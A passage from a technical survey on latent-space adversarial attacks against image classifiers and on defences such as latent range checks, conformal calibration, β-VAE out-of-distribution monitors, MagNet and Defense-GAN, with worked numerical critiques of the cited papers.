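Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, published in March, put a budget back, but in pixels. They change the code $z$ of Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\ell\big(f(t(G(z))), y\big)\right] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\big(|G(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon,\; 0\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss, $\epsilon = 16/255$ and $\lambda = 10$. The first term rewards fooling the classifier $f$ after a random resizing and cropping $t$, because other classifiers may prepare their images differently. The second charges for each pixel that changes by more than $\epsilon$. There is no bound on the code itself. The attack takes 150 steps, and after every tenth it blurs the change to the latent grids slightly to remove local artefacts.

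They built the attack against one classifier and tested it on nine, including that one. When built against ResNet-50, it fooled the classifiers 89.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 83.4 per cent for the best of seven other attacks. The gain came from the four transformers, where the average was 86.5 per cent against 72.8. On the other convolutional networks, the best pixel attack did slightly better. When built against VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the latent attack averaged 98.4 per cent and the best of the other attacks averaged 79.3.

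It also did well against defences that clean or smooth the image before classification. Across five defences, its average success rate with ResNet-50 as the source model was 70.8 per cent, compared with 47.9 per cent for the strongest rival. Shaar and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of the changes. Decoding a latent change produces broad variations that follow the shapes in the picture, and these are harder for a denoiser to separate from the image than fine speckle is.

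However, the pixel budget $\epsilon$ barely constrains the attack. If a tenth of the pixels exceeded it by 0.05, the penalty would add only 0.05 to the loss, while a fooled classifier's loss is often well above 1. The attack's success rate stayed between 89.5 and 89.9 per cent as $\epsilon$ varied from 4/255 to 32/255.

The reported image quality shows that the attack exceeds the budget. An image that obeys a limit of 16/255 on every pixel has an RMSE of at most 0.063. The attack's peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic version of RMSE, implies an RMSE of about 0.077 for the attack from ResNet-50 and 0.115 for the one from VGG-16. The six rival pixel attacks have RMSEs between about 0.04 and 0.06. The most impressive transfer result therefore comes with changes at least twice as large as those of the rival attacks.

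Removing parts of the attack shows what each contributes. The results below are for attacks built against ResNet-50.

| Version | Average success | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode only | 10.2% | 0.843 | 0.118 |
| Change the code | 96.8% | 0.614 | 0.369 |
| Add random resizing | 98.1% | 0.589 | 0.387 |
| Add resizing and smoothing | 90.3% | 0.739 | 0.237 |
| Full attack, with the pixel penalty | 89.9% | 0.742 | 0.235 |

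Smoothing improves image quality but makes the attack less successful, and the penalty has almost no effect. The first row also provides the baseline missing from *Latent Magic*. That paper's scores against ConvNeXt imply that the latent attack lowered SSIM by about 2.4 per cent relative to the reconstruction, while the pixel attack lowered it by about 19 per cent relative to the source. If the paper's autoencoder reconstructed images about as well as this closely related one, the finished latent images had an SSIM of about 0.82, which is 18 per cent below the source. Measured against the source, the latent attack would score about 21 instead of 154, just below the pixel attack's 22. This is a rough calculation across two set-ups, but it suggests that most of the tenfold gap came from the choice of baseline.

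Eight people then judged whether single images were original or modified. They rated 91.5 per cent of clean photographs as original, but only 19.0 per cent of the latent attack's images. The figures were 19.2 and 11.5 per cent for two pixel-space attacks and 57.0 per cent for an attack based on a diffusion model, though that last attack fooled the classifiers far less often. The study is small, as Shaar and colleagues acknowledge, but it suggests that changes made in latent space are not automatically harder to see.

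### Keeping the source's detail

All these attacks return the decoder's output, which is already some way from the source before the attack starts. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, published in May, avoid this by decoding both the source's code $z_s$ and the altered code $z$, and adding the difference to the source:

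$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + G(z) - G(z_s).$$

When $z = z_s$, this is exactly the source. Their autoencoder is built on VGG-16 and trained on ImageNet. They leave combining it with a diffusion model to future work.

The black-box attacker sees only the predicted label and uses up to 10,000 queries to look for the code nearest to $z_s$ in L2 distance that changes it. The search first finds a code $z_b$ on the boundary where the label changes. It then tries many tiny random steps from $z_b$, reverses those that stay on the correct side, and averages them all to estimate the direction straight across the boundary.

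Next, the search moves from $z_b$ along a semicircle whose diameter is the line from $z_s$ to $z_b$. Every other point on that arc is closer to $z_s$ than $z_b$ is. If $z_b$ is 10 away from $z_s$, turning by 30 degrees about $z_s$ gives a point at a distance of $10\cos 30^\circ \approx 8.7$. The search finds where the arc crosses the boundary again and repeats from there.

The search minimises latent distance, but Khine and colleagues report pixel L2, SSIM and LPIPS instead of latent distances. The table gives average pixel L2 on ImageNet after 10,000 queries, for 200 images or image pairs per classifier. The other four methods search in pixel space. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives one particular wrong label.

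| Method | ResNet-50, any wrong label | Vision transformer, any wrong label | ResNet-50, targeted | Vision transformer, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 4.72 | 4.30 | 69.56 | 64.98 |
| HSJA | 4.66 | 4.61 | 21.63 | 10.72 |
| CGBA | 9.45 | 1.71 | 77.88 | 13.71 |
| CGBA-H | 10.21 | 1.83 | 50.43 | 12.85 |
| Latent Geometric Chords | 2.38 | 3.10 | 12.85 | 6.34 |

The paper's headline result is a sixfold reduction for targeted attacks on ResNet-50. That figure is relative to CGBA, and the reduction is only about 1.7-fold relative to HSJA, the best competing method. For untargeted attacks on the vision transformer, CGBA makes a smaller pixel change, but the latent method scores better on SSIM (0.996 against 0.993) and LPIPS (0.010 against 0.019). Some of that advantage is expected because SSIM penalises speckle heavily.

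The targeted results may depend on access to the classifier's gradients. To start a targeted search, the method encodes an adjusted version of an image from the target class. If the resulting code does not yield that class, the method improves it by gradient descent on the classification loss. An attacker who sees only labels does not have these gradients, and the paper mentions no substitute classifier to supply them.

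Adding the difference to the source seems to remove an obstacle. On a face-identity task, an earlier attack that searches StyleGAN's latent space reached an LPIPS of 0.053 after 10,000 queries, while this method reached 0.003, even though its autoencoder had not been trained on faces. In any one attack, $z_s$ is fixed and only $z$ varies, so the images the attacker can reach are a shifted copy of the decoder's own outputs. The shift makes this copy pass exactly through the source, but it adds no dimensions. Khine and colleagues' second explanation, that the differences between pairs of decoded images can fill a space of up to twice the latent code's dimension, therefore doesn't apply within a single attack.

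The choice of autoencoder still affects the size of the pixel change, which in targeted attacks on the vision transformer averaged 6.34 with an autoencoder built on VGG-16 and 10.85 with one built on ResNet-50. The latent distance also means something different here than it does for the other attacks, because the final image is not the decoder's output for $z$. Encoding that image may not return $z$, so its measured latent distance from the source may differ from the distance the search minimised.

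## Learning a normal range for each latent factor

To fool a classifier by thickening a 7, an attacker may need strokes thicker than people normally write. Wang and colleagues suggest a defence against their own attack that would exploit this. The defender trains the same kind of autoencoder on relevant data and then finds the normal range of each latent factor. They give the idea one sentence and no procedure, but a simple version of such a range check would work like this:

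1. Train an encoder on clean images and set aside other clean images that it never sees in training.
2. Encode the held-out images and record the value of every factor.
3. For each factor, choose a lower and an upper limit that cut off a small share of the values at each end, such as the lowest and highest 0.5 per cent.
4. Encode each new input and flag it if any factor lies outside its limits.

Step 3 uses quantiles because a fixed width would suit some factors and not others. *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (2022) makes this point about the values inside a classifier. A change of 1.0 in a value allows very different amounts of visible change depending on whether the value starts at 0 or 15.

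The range check tests whether an image's latent values are normal, while a limit on latent distance restricts how far they can move from the source image's values. Measuring that distance requires the source's latent code, but the defender receives only the possibly altered image. If the thickness factor is 2.3, the image could be a clean 7 with thick strokes, or a 7 whose factor was raised from 0.1. A defender who had the source could classify the source instead. The two measures can also disagree. With limits at −3.5 and 3.5, a step from 3.4 to 3.6 has a latent distance of only 0.2 but fails the check, while a step from −2 to 2 has a distance of 4 and passes.

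Wang and colleagues nevertheless used distance to represent the defence in their experiments. They varied the maximum latent distance allowed for a successful adversarial example and treated each limit as a defence of a different strength. The attack succeeded less often as the limit tightened. These results show how often small latent changes are enough for the attack to succeed. Because the team never fitted the ranges, the results don't show how many altered images a range check would catch or how many clean ones it would flag.

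The abstract of the journal version, *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation in Latent Space*, describes only the attack. *Defending Adversarial Attacks via Semantic Feature Manipulation* (Wang, 2020) proposes a detector, but it tests whether the classifier's output stays the same when the latent code is changed, not whether the code is within a normal range.

### False alarms across many factors

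Suppose the code has 20 independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution for clean inputs. An interval of ±2.58 contains 99 per cent of one factor's values. But a clean input passes only if all 20 factors lie inside their intervals, so the false alarm rate is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.182.$$

The check would flag almost one clean input in five. To flag only 1 per cent of clean inputs, each interval must contain $0.99^{1/20} \approx 0.9995$ of the values, which requires limits of about ±3.48.

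Dependence between the factors lowers the total false-alarm rate. If all 20 always moved together, 99 per cent intervals would give a total rate of 1 per cent. Whatever the dependence, the total can't exceed the sum of the individual rates, so a rate of 0.05 per cent for each factor guarantees a total of at most 1 per cent. The limits are still ±3.48 to two decimal places.

A defender could keep the narrower limits and require more than one factor to be out of range before flagging an input. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a similar rule for a classifier's neurons, which flags an input if the number of neurons outside their bounds exceeds a threshold. With 20 independent factors and 99 per cent intervals, requiring at least two factors to be out of range would cut the false alarm rate from 18.2 to 1.7 per cent. The rule would be a poor choice against Wang and colleagues'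 attack, because that attack moves only one factor.

The ±3.48 limit also assumes that the values are standard normal. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) tests this for each factor of its VAEs with the Anderson–Darling test, which measures how well a sample fits a given distribution. If the check uses the encoder's means, the assumption is likely to fail even for a well-trained VAE. Training pushes the random draws around the means towards a standard normal distribution, so the means vary less than the draws. If the encoder reports a standard deviation of 0.6 for every image and the draws have a variance of 1, the means have a variance of $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$ and a standard deviation of 0.8. A limit of 3.48 is then 4.35 standard deviations from the centre, and clean images will almost never reach it.

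Taking the limits from held-out images avoids the assumption but needs a lot of data. A limit of 3.48 cuts off one value in 4,000 at each end, and 2,000 images are too few to estimate that point reliably. The widest limits they can give are each factor's lowest and highest values. For a given factor, a new clean image is equally likely to take any rank among the 2,001 values, so it falls outside these limits with probability 2/2,001. Over 20 factors, the false alarm rate is at most 40/2,001, or about 2 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would take 3,999 images.

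### Boxes, balls and ellipsoids

The codes that a range check accepts form a box. A defender could instead limit the norm of the code, which accepts a ball around the origin. A third test uses Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the factors vary together:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-m)},$$

where $m$ is the average clean code and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the clean codes. This measures how far a code is from the average, relative to how much clean codes vary in that direction. The accepted region is an ellipsoid. For independent standard normal factors, Mahalanobis distance is the same as the norm.

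Suppose that there are 20 standard normal factors. The first two have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because people who write thick digits also write wide ones, and the rest are independent. For a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent, the box test needs a limit of 3.48 on each factor, the norm test a limit of 6.21 and the Mahalanobis test a limit of 6.13. The three tests disagree about the following codes, in which any factor not mentioned is zero.

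| Code | Box | Norm | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One independent factor at 4 | flags | accepts (4.00) | accepts (4.00) |
| All 20 factors at 1.5 | accepts | flags (6.71) | flags (6.55) |
| First two factors at 2 and −2 | accepts | accepts (2.83) | flags (8.94) |

In the last row, both values are ordinary but their combination is unusual, so only the test that accounts for the correlation between the factors detects it. If the factors are thickness and width, the digit is thick and narrow.

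All three accept a code of 20 zeros, even though clean codes rarely come near it. If the factors are independent, only about 1 per cent of clean codes have a norm below 2.9. A defender could add a lower limit on the norm to reject codes that are too close to average.

The best shape for the normal region depends on how the abnormal inputs are distributed. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that if they are spread evenly over the space, the best detector flags inputs where clean data has low density. For independent standard normal codes, this is the norm test, which accepts codes inside a ball centred at the origin. This ball is the smallest region that holds 99 per cent of clean codes. With 20 factors, a box that holds the same share has almost 500 times the volume.

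However, attacks aren't spread evenly across factors, and by a rough estimate the box does better against changes to one factor. The estimate is based on independent standard normal factors, steps that go up or down regardless of the source's value, and the average latent distances that Wang and colleagues report. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the box would flag about 11 per cent of one-factor steps of 2.23, and the norm test about 6 per cent. For the sharpened attack's steps of 1.16, both would flag about 2 per cent, barely more than the false alarm rate. Random noise with a length of 7.01 is much easier to detect. If that code also has 20 factors, the box would flag about 70 per cent of the altered codes and the norm test nearly all of them.

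This estimate assumes that encoding the altered image returns the code the attacker chose. Still, it suggests that a range check with few false alarms would miss most of Wang and colleagues' one-factor examples, even if the attacker made no effort to avoid the check.

### One box or several

The limits can cover all digits together or each digit separately. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, built a monitor with separate limits for each class, using the neurons in a classifier's late layers instead of an autoencoder's factors. They built this monitor to detect inputs from classes the classifier had never learned.

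For each class, the method runs the correctly classified training images through the classifier and records the neurons' values. It sorts these into groups with k-means, adding groups until the fit improves by no more than a set amount. For each group, it stores every neuron's lowest and highest value, which together define a box. For a new input, the monitor looks up the boxes for the class that the classifier predicts and accepts the input if its neuron values lie in any of them. Checking a box takes only two comparisons per neuron.

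Applied to latent codes, this would require an altered 7 that is classified as a 1 to have a code typical of 1s. The check could then catch the image even if its code is normal for a 7. But it works only if the codes of 7s and 1s differ. Wang and colleagues train their encoder to remove information about the digit, and if that training succeeded completely, every digit would have the same ranges. A defender who copies their autoencoder therefore loses most of the benefit of separate ranges for each digit, and would do better with an encoder that keeps this information.

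Splitting a class into groups matters when there is a gap in its values. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) gives a two-neuron example in which the correctly classified inputs of one class form two groups. The first neuron's values lie between 0.078 and 0.222 in one group and between 0.69 and 0.79 in the other. For inputs wrongly assigned to that class, they fall in the gap, from 0.289 to 0.389. The second neuron shows the same pattern. A single interval per neuron covering both groups would therefore accept all the known mistakes. The paper's monitor keeps separate boxes for correct and incorrect classifications, so it can also recognise a region where the classifier has made mistakes before.

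Henzinger and colleagues prove that their monitor never rejects an input used to build it, so you can't measure its false alarm rate on the training images. They also point out that an input with values inside the box doesn't necessarily belong to the class, since the box covers many combinations of values that never occurred in training. Enlarging the boxes lowers the false alarm rate but lets in more of these combinations.

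A latent value outside its normal range does not show that the classifier is wrong. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) searched a classifier's internal codes for outliers and found that the classifier could still handle some inputs unlike its training data.

### Which factors to check

A VAE may ignore some of its factors. For these, the encoder returns a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 for every image. If the check uses means, the learned range may be as narrow as −0.02 to 0.02, and the check will react to fluctuations that make no visible difference. If it uses random draws, it will be testing noise. Either way, the factor adds false alarms but provides no information about the image. If only five of 20 factors are informative, checking just those five allows limits of ±3.09 instead of ±3.48 at a total false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

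*Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) scores each factor by how much information it captures, on the reasoning that an informative factor's distribution should vary from one input to another. A defender could use this score to decide which factors to keep.

Entangled factors are harder to deal with. The same paper suggests that a factor may encode a mixture of properties because one property may need more capacity than a single factor has, or because the model may not have separated the properties well.

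If the thickness and slant axes turn by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example, a digit with thickness 3.6 and slant 0 gets the code (2.55, 2.55) and passes limits of 3.48 that would otherwise flag it. Its norm is still 3.6, and its Mahalanobis distance is unchanged if the defender recalculates the covariance. The range check is the only one of the three tests that depends on the direction of the axes, and images alone can't determine that direction. So if the factors are badly entangled, the range check loses its main advantage over the other two tests.

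### Setting the limit by conformal calibration

Estimating 40 extreme limits separately wastes data. A defender can instead combine the factors into one score,

$$s(x) = \max_j \frac{|z_j - c_j|}{w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is the centre of factor $j$'s normal range and $w_j$ is half its width. Flagging every input whose score exceeds some limit is still a range check, but all the intervals now widen or narrow together. Only one limit needs estimating, and at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent about 20 of 2,000 clean images lie beyond it.

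Conformal calibration sets that limit without assuming any particular distribution. The defender computes the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of $n$ held-out clean images and gives each new input the p-value

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The check flags the input if $p(x) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the target false alarm rate. With 2,000 clean images and $\alpha = 0.01$, it flags an input if fewer than 20 of them score at least as high as the input.

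The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the clean images and the new one is equally likely. If the new input is clean, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so its chance of being in the top 1 per cent is at most 1 per cent. *GridAnchor* (2026), which uses these p-values to check claims made by AI agents that help run an energy system, also states that if no two scores are equal, the false alarm rate is at least $\alpha - 1/(n+1)$. This is only slightly below the allowed rate $\alpha$ when $n$ is large.

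*ConfHit* (2026) uses conformal p-values in generative design and requires the scoring function to come from data independent of the calibration set. For a range check, the centres and widths must therefore come from different images than the ones used to set the final limit.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that the basic guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. A defender has only one such set, and it may by chance contain too few unusual images. With 2,000 independent images and a target of 1 per cent, the true false-alarm rate exceeds the target for about 47 per cent of calibration sets, although usually not by much.

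*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) corrects for this with a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below the target with a chosen probability. In the example, the defender could flag an input only if fewer than 14 clean images score at least as high. The true rate would then average 0.7 per cent and stay below 1 per cent in about 93 per cent of cases. Bates and colleagues also derive a bound that holds for every threshold at once, which lets the defender compare thresholds before choosing one.

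*GridAnchor* calibrates six types of claim separately. A defender could likewise calibrate separately for each class the classifier predicts. Otherwise, one digit could have a high false alarm rate while low rates for the others keep the average down. Each class then needs at least 99 calibration images, because with fewer, the smallest possible p-value is above 0.01 and the check cannot flag any image at that level.

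*GridAnchor* also combines many tests in a way that could suit latent factors. It sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$th is at most $\alpha i/m$, and flags the first $i$. Suppose two of 20 factors each have a p-value of 0.0009. Neither is below the usual limit of $0.01/20 = 0.0005$, but the second is below $0.01 \times 2/20 = 0.001$, so the procedure flags both. If the factors are independent, the total false alarm rate is still at most 1 per cent. This makes the check more sensitive to an attack that moves a few factors moderately, and no less sensitive to one that moves a single factor a long way.

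Video frames are not exchangeable, because each frame resembles the one before it. False alarms also accumulate over a run. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per frame, a run of 260 frames would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the frames were independent. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) deal with both problems by treating each complete run as one calibration example. A defender can do this by recording only the highest score in each clean run. The limit then bounds the chance of any false alarm during a new run, but 2,000 frames from eight runs count as only eight examples, so the smallest possible p-value is one in nine.

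These guarantees apply only to clean inputs, so they don't establish how many attacks the check will catch. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* cites a theorem by Fang and colleagues that no method can learn to detect every kind of abnormal input perfectly from normal data alone.

### A monitor for a simulated car

Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a related monitor for a self-driving car in the CARLA simulator. A neural network steers the car using camera images. In one example, rain heavier than any in the training images caused steering errors, and the car crashed into a roadside wall. The monitor is meant to detect such conditions so the car can switch to the simulator's autopilot.

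They used 4,000 images to train a β-VAE and 2,000 for calibration. They chose the number of factors and the value of β by maximising the mutual information gap. For each visible property, this gap is the information the most informative factor gives about it minus the information the second most informative gives, divided by the property's entropy. A score of 1 would mean that each property had one factor that captured it completely. Their best setting, 30 factors and β = 1.4, scored 0.0018, so by this measure the code was hardly disentangled.

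To choose which factors to monitor, they then calculated how much each factor's KL term changed between consecutive images in a scene. They took the four factors that varied most across scenes with different amounts of rain and the four that varied most across scenes with different brightness. These two sets contained five distinct factors. Factor 2 varied most with rain and factor 25 most with brightness, but both factors were in both sets.

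The monitor's score is the KL term from the VAE's training loss, averaged over the selected factors. It grows with the squared norm of the code (the sum of the squared means), so it is closer to a norm test than to a range check. The rest of the score depends on the variance the encoder outputs for each factor.

Because the score is an average, uninformative factors can hide an extreme value. Suppose every factor has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a mean of 1 or −1, so each factor's KL term is 1.63. Moving one mean to 4 raises that factor's term to 9.13. The average over five factors rises from 1.63 to 3.13, but the average over 30 factors rises only to 1.88.

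The monitor converts each score to a p-value and combines the last 20 of them:

$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=t-19}^{t} \epsilon\, p_i^{\epsilon-1}\, d\epsilon.$$

For independent clean images, $M_t$ has an expected value of about 1, and it grows quickly when low p-values persist. At each frame, the monitor subtracts 14 from the logarithm of $M_t$ and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 100. This filters out brief fluctuations, but the alarm comes an average of 12.6 frames late, or about one second. The printed formula for the p-value leaves out the added 1, so an image with a higher score than every calibration image would get a p-value of zero and make $M_t$ infinite.

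Selecting factors improved detection. The table compares monitors that use five selected factors with monitors that use all of them, for the same total number of factors and the same β. The F1 score combines the share of abnormal images that the monitor detects with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Factors in the code | β | F1 with five selected | F1 with all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.0 | 95.8% | 85.9% |
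| 30 | 1.2 | 94.9% | 89.7% |
| 40 | 1.0 | 84.7% | 69.0% |

The setting with β = 1.4 reached 97.0 per cent with five factors, only slightly better than the ordinary VAE with β = 1. It had a clearer advantage on minimum sensitivity, Ramakrishna and colleagues' term for the lower of the rain and brightness results, scoring 96 per cent against the ordinary VAE's 63. They define sensitivity as the share of abnormal images caught, but their formulas for precision and recall are swapped. If they calculated sensitivity as printed, it is the share of alarms that were correct. The swap doesn't affect F1, which treats precision and recall equally.

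Monitoring individual factors can also help explain an alarm. Ramakrishna and colleagues ran separate monitors on factor 2 for rain and factor 25 for brightness. On an unfamiliar road in normal weather, the main monitor raised an alarm but these two did not, which correctly suggested that something other than rain or brightness had changed.

The evidence on false alarms is limited. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds by looking at false positives in trial runs, so the conformal guarantee doesn't cover the final alarm. They also don't report its false alarm rate. The CARLA tests used five scenes of 260 images, and only one scene stayed normal throughout.

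They also tested the monitor on a small set of real road photographs, where it flagged 65 of 70 abnormal images and none of the 30 normal ones. Zero false alarms in 30 independent images would still be consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to 9.5 per cent, and consecutive photographs provide less evidence than independent ones. The abnormal images in both tests had unusual weather, roads or traffic, but none was an adversarial example, so the F1 scores don't measure how well the monitor detects attacks.

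### Replacing the encoder

A defender who retrains the encoder has to learn the ranges again, because factor 2 may no longer track rain, and rain may now affect several factors.

In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) address this problem when replacing a large encoder with a smaller one for a car's onboard computer. They train the small encoder to reproduce the large one's mean and standard deviation for each factor. When rain changes, the factors that represent rain in the large encoder must carry the same information in the small one, and the other factors must be no more affected by rain than in the large encoder. Training requires groups of images with the same amount of rain or the same background, but no examples of abnormal conditions.

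Their detector uses three factors for rain and six for background. For each property, it groups the clean codes with k-means, fits a mixture of normal distributions around the group centres, and flags an image whose probability of belonging to the mixture is too low. Unlike a single interval per factor, the mixture allows for gaps between groups.

They tested the detector on CARLA images with unfamiliar rain or backgrounds. Removing half the neurons in each layer cut the encoder from 12.4 to 4.4 megabytes and the average running time from 132 to 54 milliseconds. The AUROC (the chance that a random abnormal image gets a more abnormal score than a random normal one) fell from 97 to about 86 per cent for rain and from 88 to about 80 per cent for background, though they describe performance as preserved. A defender who keeps the same axes doesn't need to rediscover which factors represent rain,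 but still needs to recalibrate the limits on the smaller encoder's codes.

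## Other tests a defender can run in latent space

Suppose an encoder turns the 784 pixels of a digit into 20 latent factors, each a weighted sum of the pixels. An attacker can then change the image in at least 764 independent directions without changing any of the factors. A range check can't detect such a change, however large it is. But the decoder returns the same image as before, so the change raises the reconstruction error. If a clean 7 has a reconstruction RMSE of 0.05, adding an unrelated pattern with an RMSE of 0.2 raises the error to $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.206$.

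Real encoders aren't linear but have the same weakness. *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022) found that MNIST autoencoders with few latent factors turned images from outside the dataset into ordinary-looking digits. The meaningless noise that Sun and colleagues made also decoded to normal digits. Inputs like these may well have ordinary latent values.

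Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, argue that reconstruction error misses inputs whose latent codes are far from those of any clean input but which the decoder can still reproduce. They added the Mahalanobis distance of the code to the reconstruction error and report that this often improved detection.

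### A threshold on reconstruction error

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, built a defence from autoencoders trained only on clean images. For an input $x$, with $A(x)$ for the image that the autoencoder returns, their detector computes

$$e_p(x) = \|x - A(x)\|_p$$

and flags the input if the error exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on held-out clean images to meet a chosen false alarm rate. (The paper says it picks the highest threshold that meets the rate, but it must mean the lowest, since raising a threshold only reduces false alarms.)

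The L1 norm is more sensitive than the L2 norm to faint changes across the whole image. One pixel off by 1 and 100 pixels each off by 0.1 both give an L2 error of 1, but the L1 errors are 1 and 10. On MNIST, Meng and Chen used one detector with each norm and allowed each a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

A faint attack may raise the error too little to cross the threshold. For CIFAR-10, they added a detector that compares the classifier's probabilities for $x$ with those for $A(x)$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

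$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

When a classifier is very confident, the difference may barely show in its probabilities. With two classes, a lead of 20 in the raw scores and a lead of 10 both give probabilities above 99.99 per cent. Dividing the scores by 10 first changes these probabilities to 88 and 73 per cent. The defence used this detector twice, dividing the scores by 10 and by 40, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent each, alongside a reconstruction detector with a rate of 0.5 per cent.

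MagNet also repairs inputs. If no detector flags $x$, the classifier receives the autoencoder's reconstruction $A(x)$ instead, which may no longer contain the perturbation. The results below count an adversarial example as handled if a detector flags it or the classifier labels the repaired image correctly, so they are not detection rates. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and its L0 version minimises the number of changed pixels.

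| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

MagNet also handled every example from the single-step gradient attack on MNIST, but the attack's budgets were only 0.005 and 0.01, at which the undefended classifier was already 96.8 and 91.1 per cent accurate. On clean images, MagNet lowered accuracy from 99.4 to 99.1 per cent on MNIST and from 90.6 to 86.8 per cent on CIFAR-10.

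When Meng and Chen set the Carlini–Wagner attack to produce more confident errors on CIFAR-10, the perturbations grew, so MagNet's detectors caught more of the adversarial examples and its repair step fixed fewer. MagNet was weakest at intermediate confidence levels, but still detected or repaired over 80 per cent of the examples there.

In all these tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the parameters of the defence. When the attacker also knew the autoencoder used for repair, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about zero. Meng and Chen then trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each use, which brought accuracy back to about 81 per cent. One would expect this from an attack built against a single autoencoder, because it succeeds when the defender picks that one, while the other seven each leave accuracy at around 92 per cent. They removed the detectors for this test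 and didn't try an attack on all eight autoencoders at once. Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed MagNet more than 99 per cent of the time by attacking their own copy of it (*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*). Lu, Chen and colleagues bypassed it without using any knowledge of the defence (*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, 2018).

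### The nearest image the generator can make

A network with enough capacity can learn to copy almost anything. One of MagNet's MNIST autoencoders has hidden layers of 2,352 numbers for a 784-pixel image, so it need not discard a perturbation. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) instead uses a GAN's generator, which can only produce images from a short code. The defence searches, as Stutz and colleagues did, for the code $z^*$ whose decoded image $G(z^*)$ is closest to $x$, and gives that image to the classifier.

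The defence has no encoder for an attacker to mislead, but it needs a separate search for each image. The main tests used 200 steps of gradient descent from each of 10 random starting codes. The search took about 0.7 seconds per digit.

A defender can also use the remaining error $\|G(z^*) - x\|_2^2$ to detect adversarial examples, by flagging any input whose error exceeds a threshold. Samangouei and colleagues report performance as curves over all thresholds, not as a detection rate at a chosen false alarm rate. Detection improved with more optimisation steps and more starting codes, but was difficult at low false alarm rates when the perturbation was very small.

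Searching from more starting codes greatly improves accuracy, because a single search can get stuck on the wrong digit. In one MNIST test with 100 steps, one start gave 70 per cent accuracy on clean images and 53 per cent on attacked ones, while 20 starts gave 99.7 and 94.6 per cent. With 10 starts, accuracy on attacked images peaked at 93.3 per cent after 400 steps and fell to 90.8 per cent after 1,600, because a longer search begins to reproduce the perturbation as well.

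Samangouei and colleagues tested a black-box attacker, who builds examples against a substitute classifier, and a white-box attacker, who knows the classifier, the generator and the random starting codes. The black-box attack, a single gradient step with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, cut the accuracy of undefended MNIST classifiers to between 21 and 81 per cent. Defense-GAN raised this to between 88 and 94 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images of the same size, Defense-GAN reached only 37 to 59 per cent, although people also struggle to recognise clothes under that much noise.

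The defence did better against white-box attacks than against black-box ones, which is a warning sign. Under a single-step attack with the same budget, one MNIST classifier kept 98.8 per cent accuracy against the white-box attacker and 91 to 93 per cent against black-box attackers. A white-box attacker can always use the black-box examples, so the true white-box accuracy can't be higher than the black-box figure, and the white-box attack tested was evidently weak. Samangouei and colleagues explain that the attacker would have to compute gradients back through every step of the search, and they count this difficulty as a strength of the defence. Their CelebA results call for the same caution. Gender classifiers kept 75 to 82 per cent accuracy under the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with about 95 per cent on clean faces.

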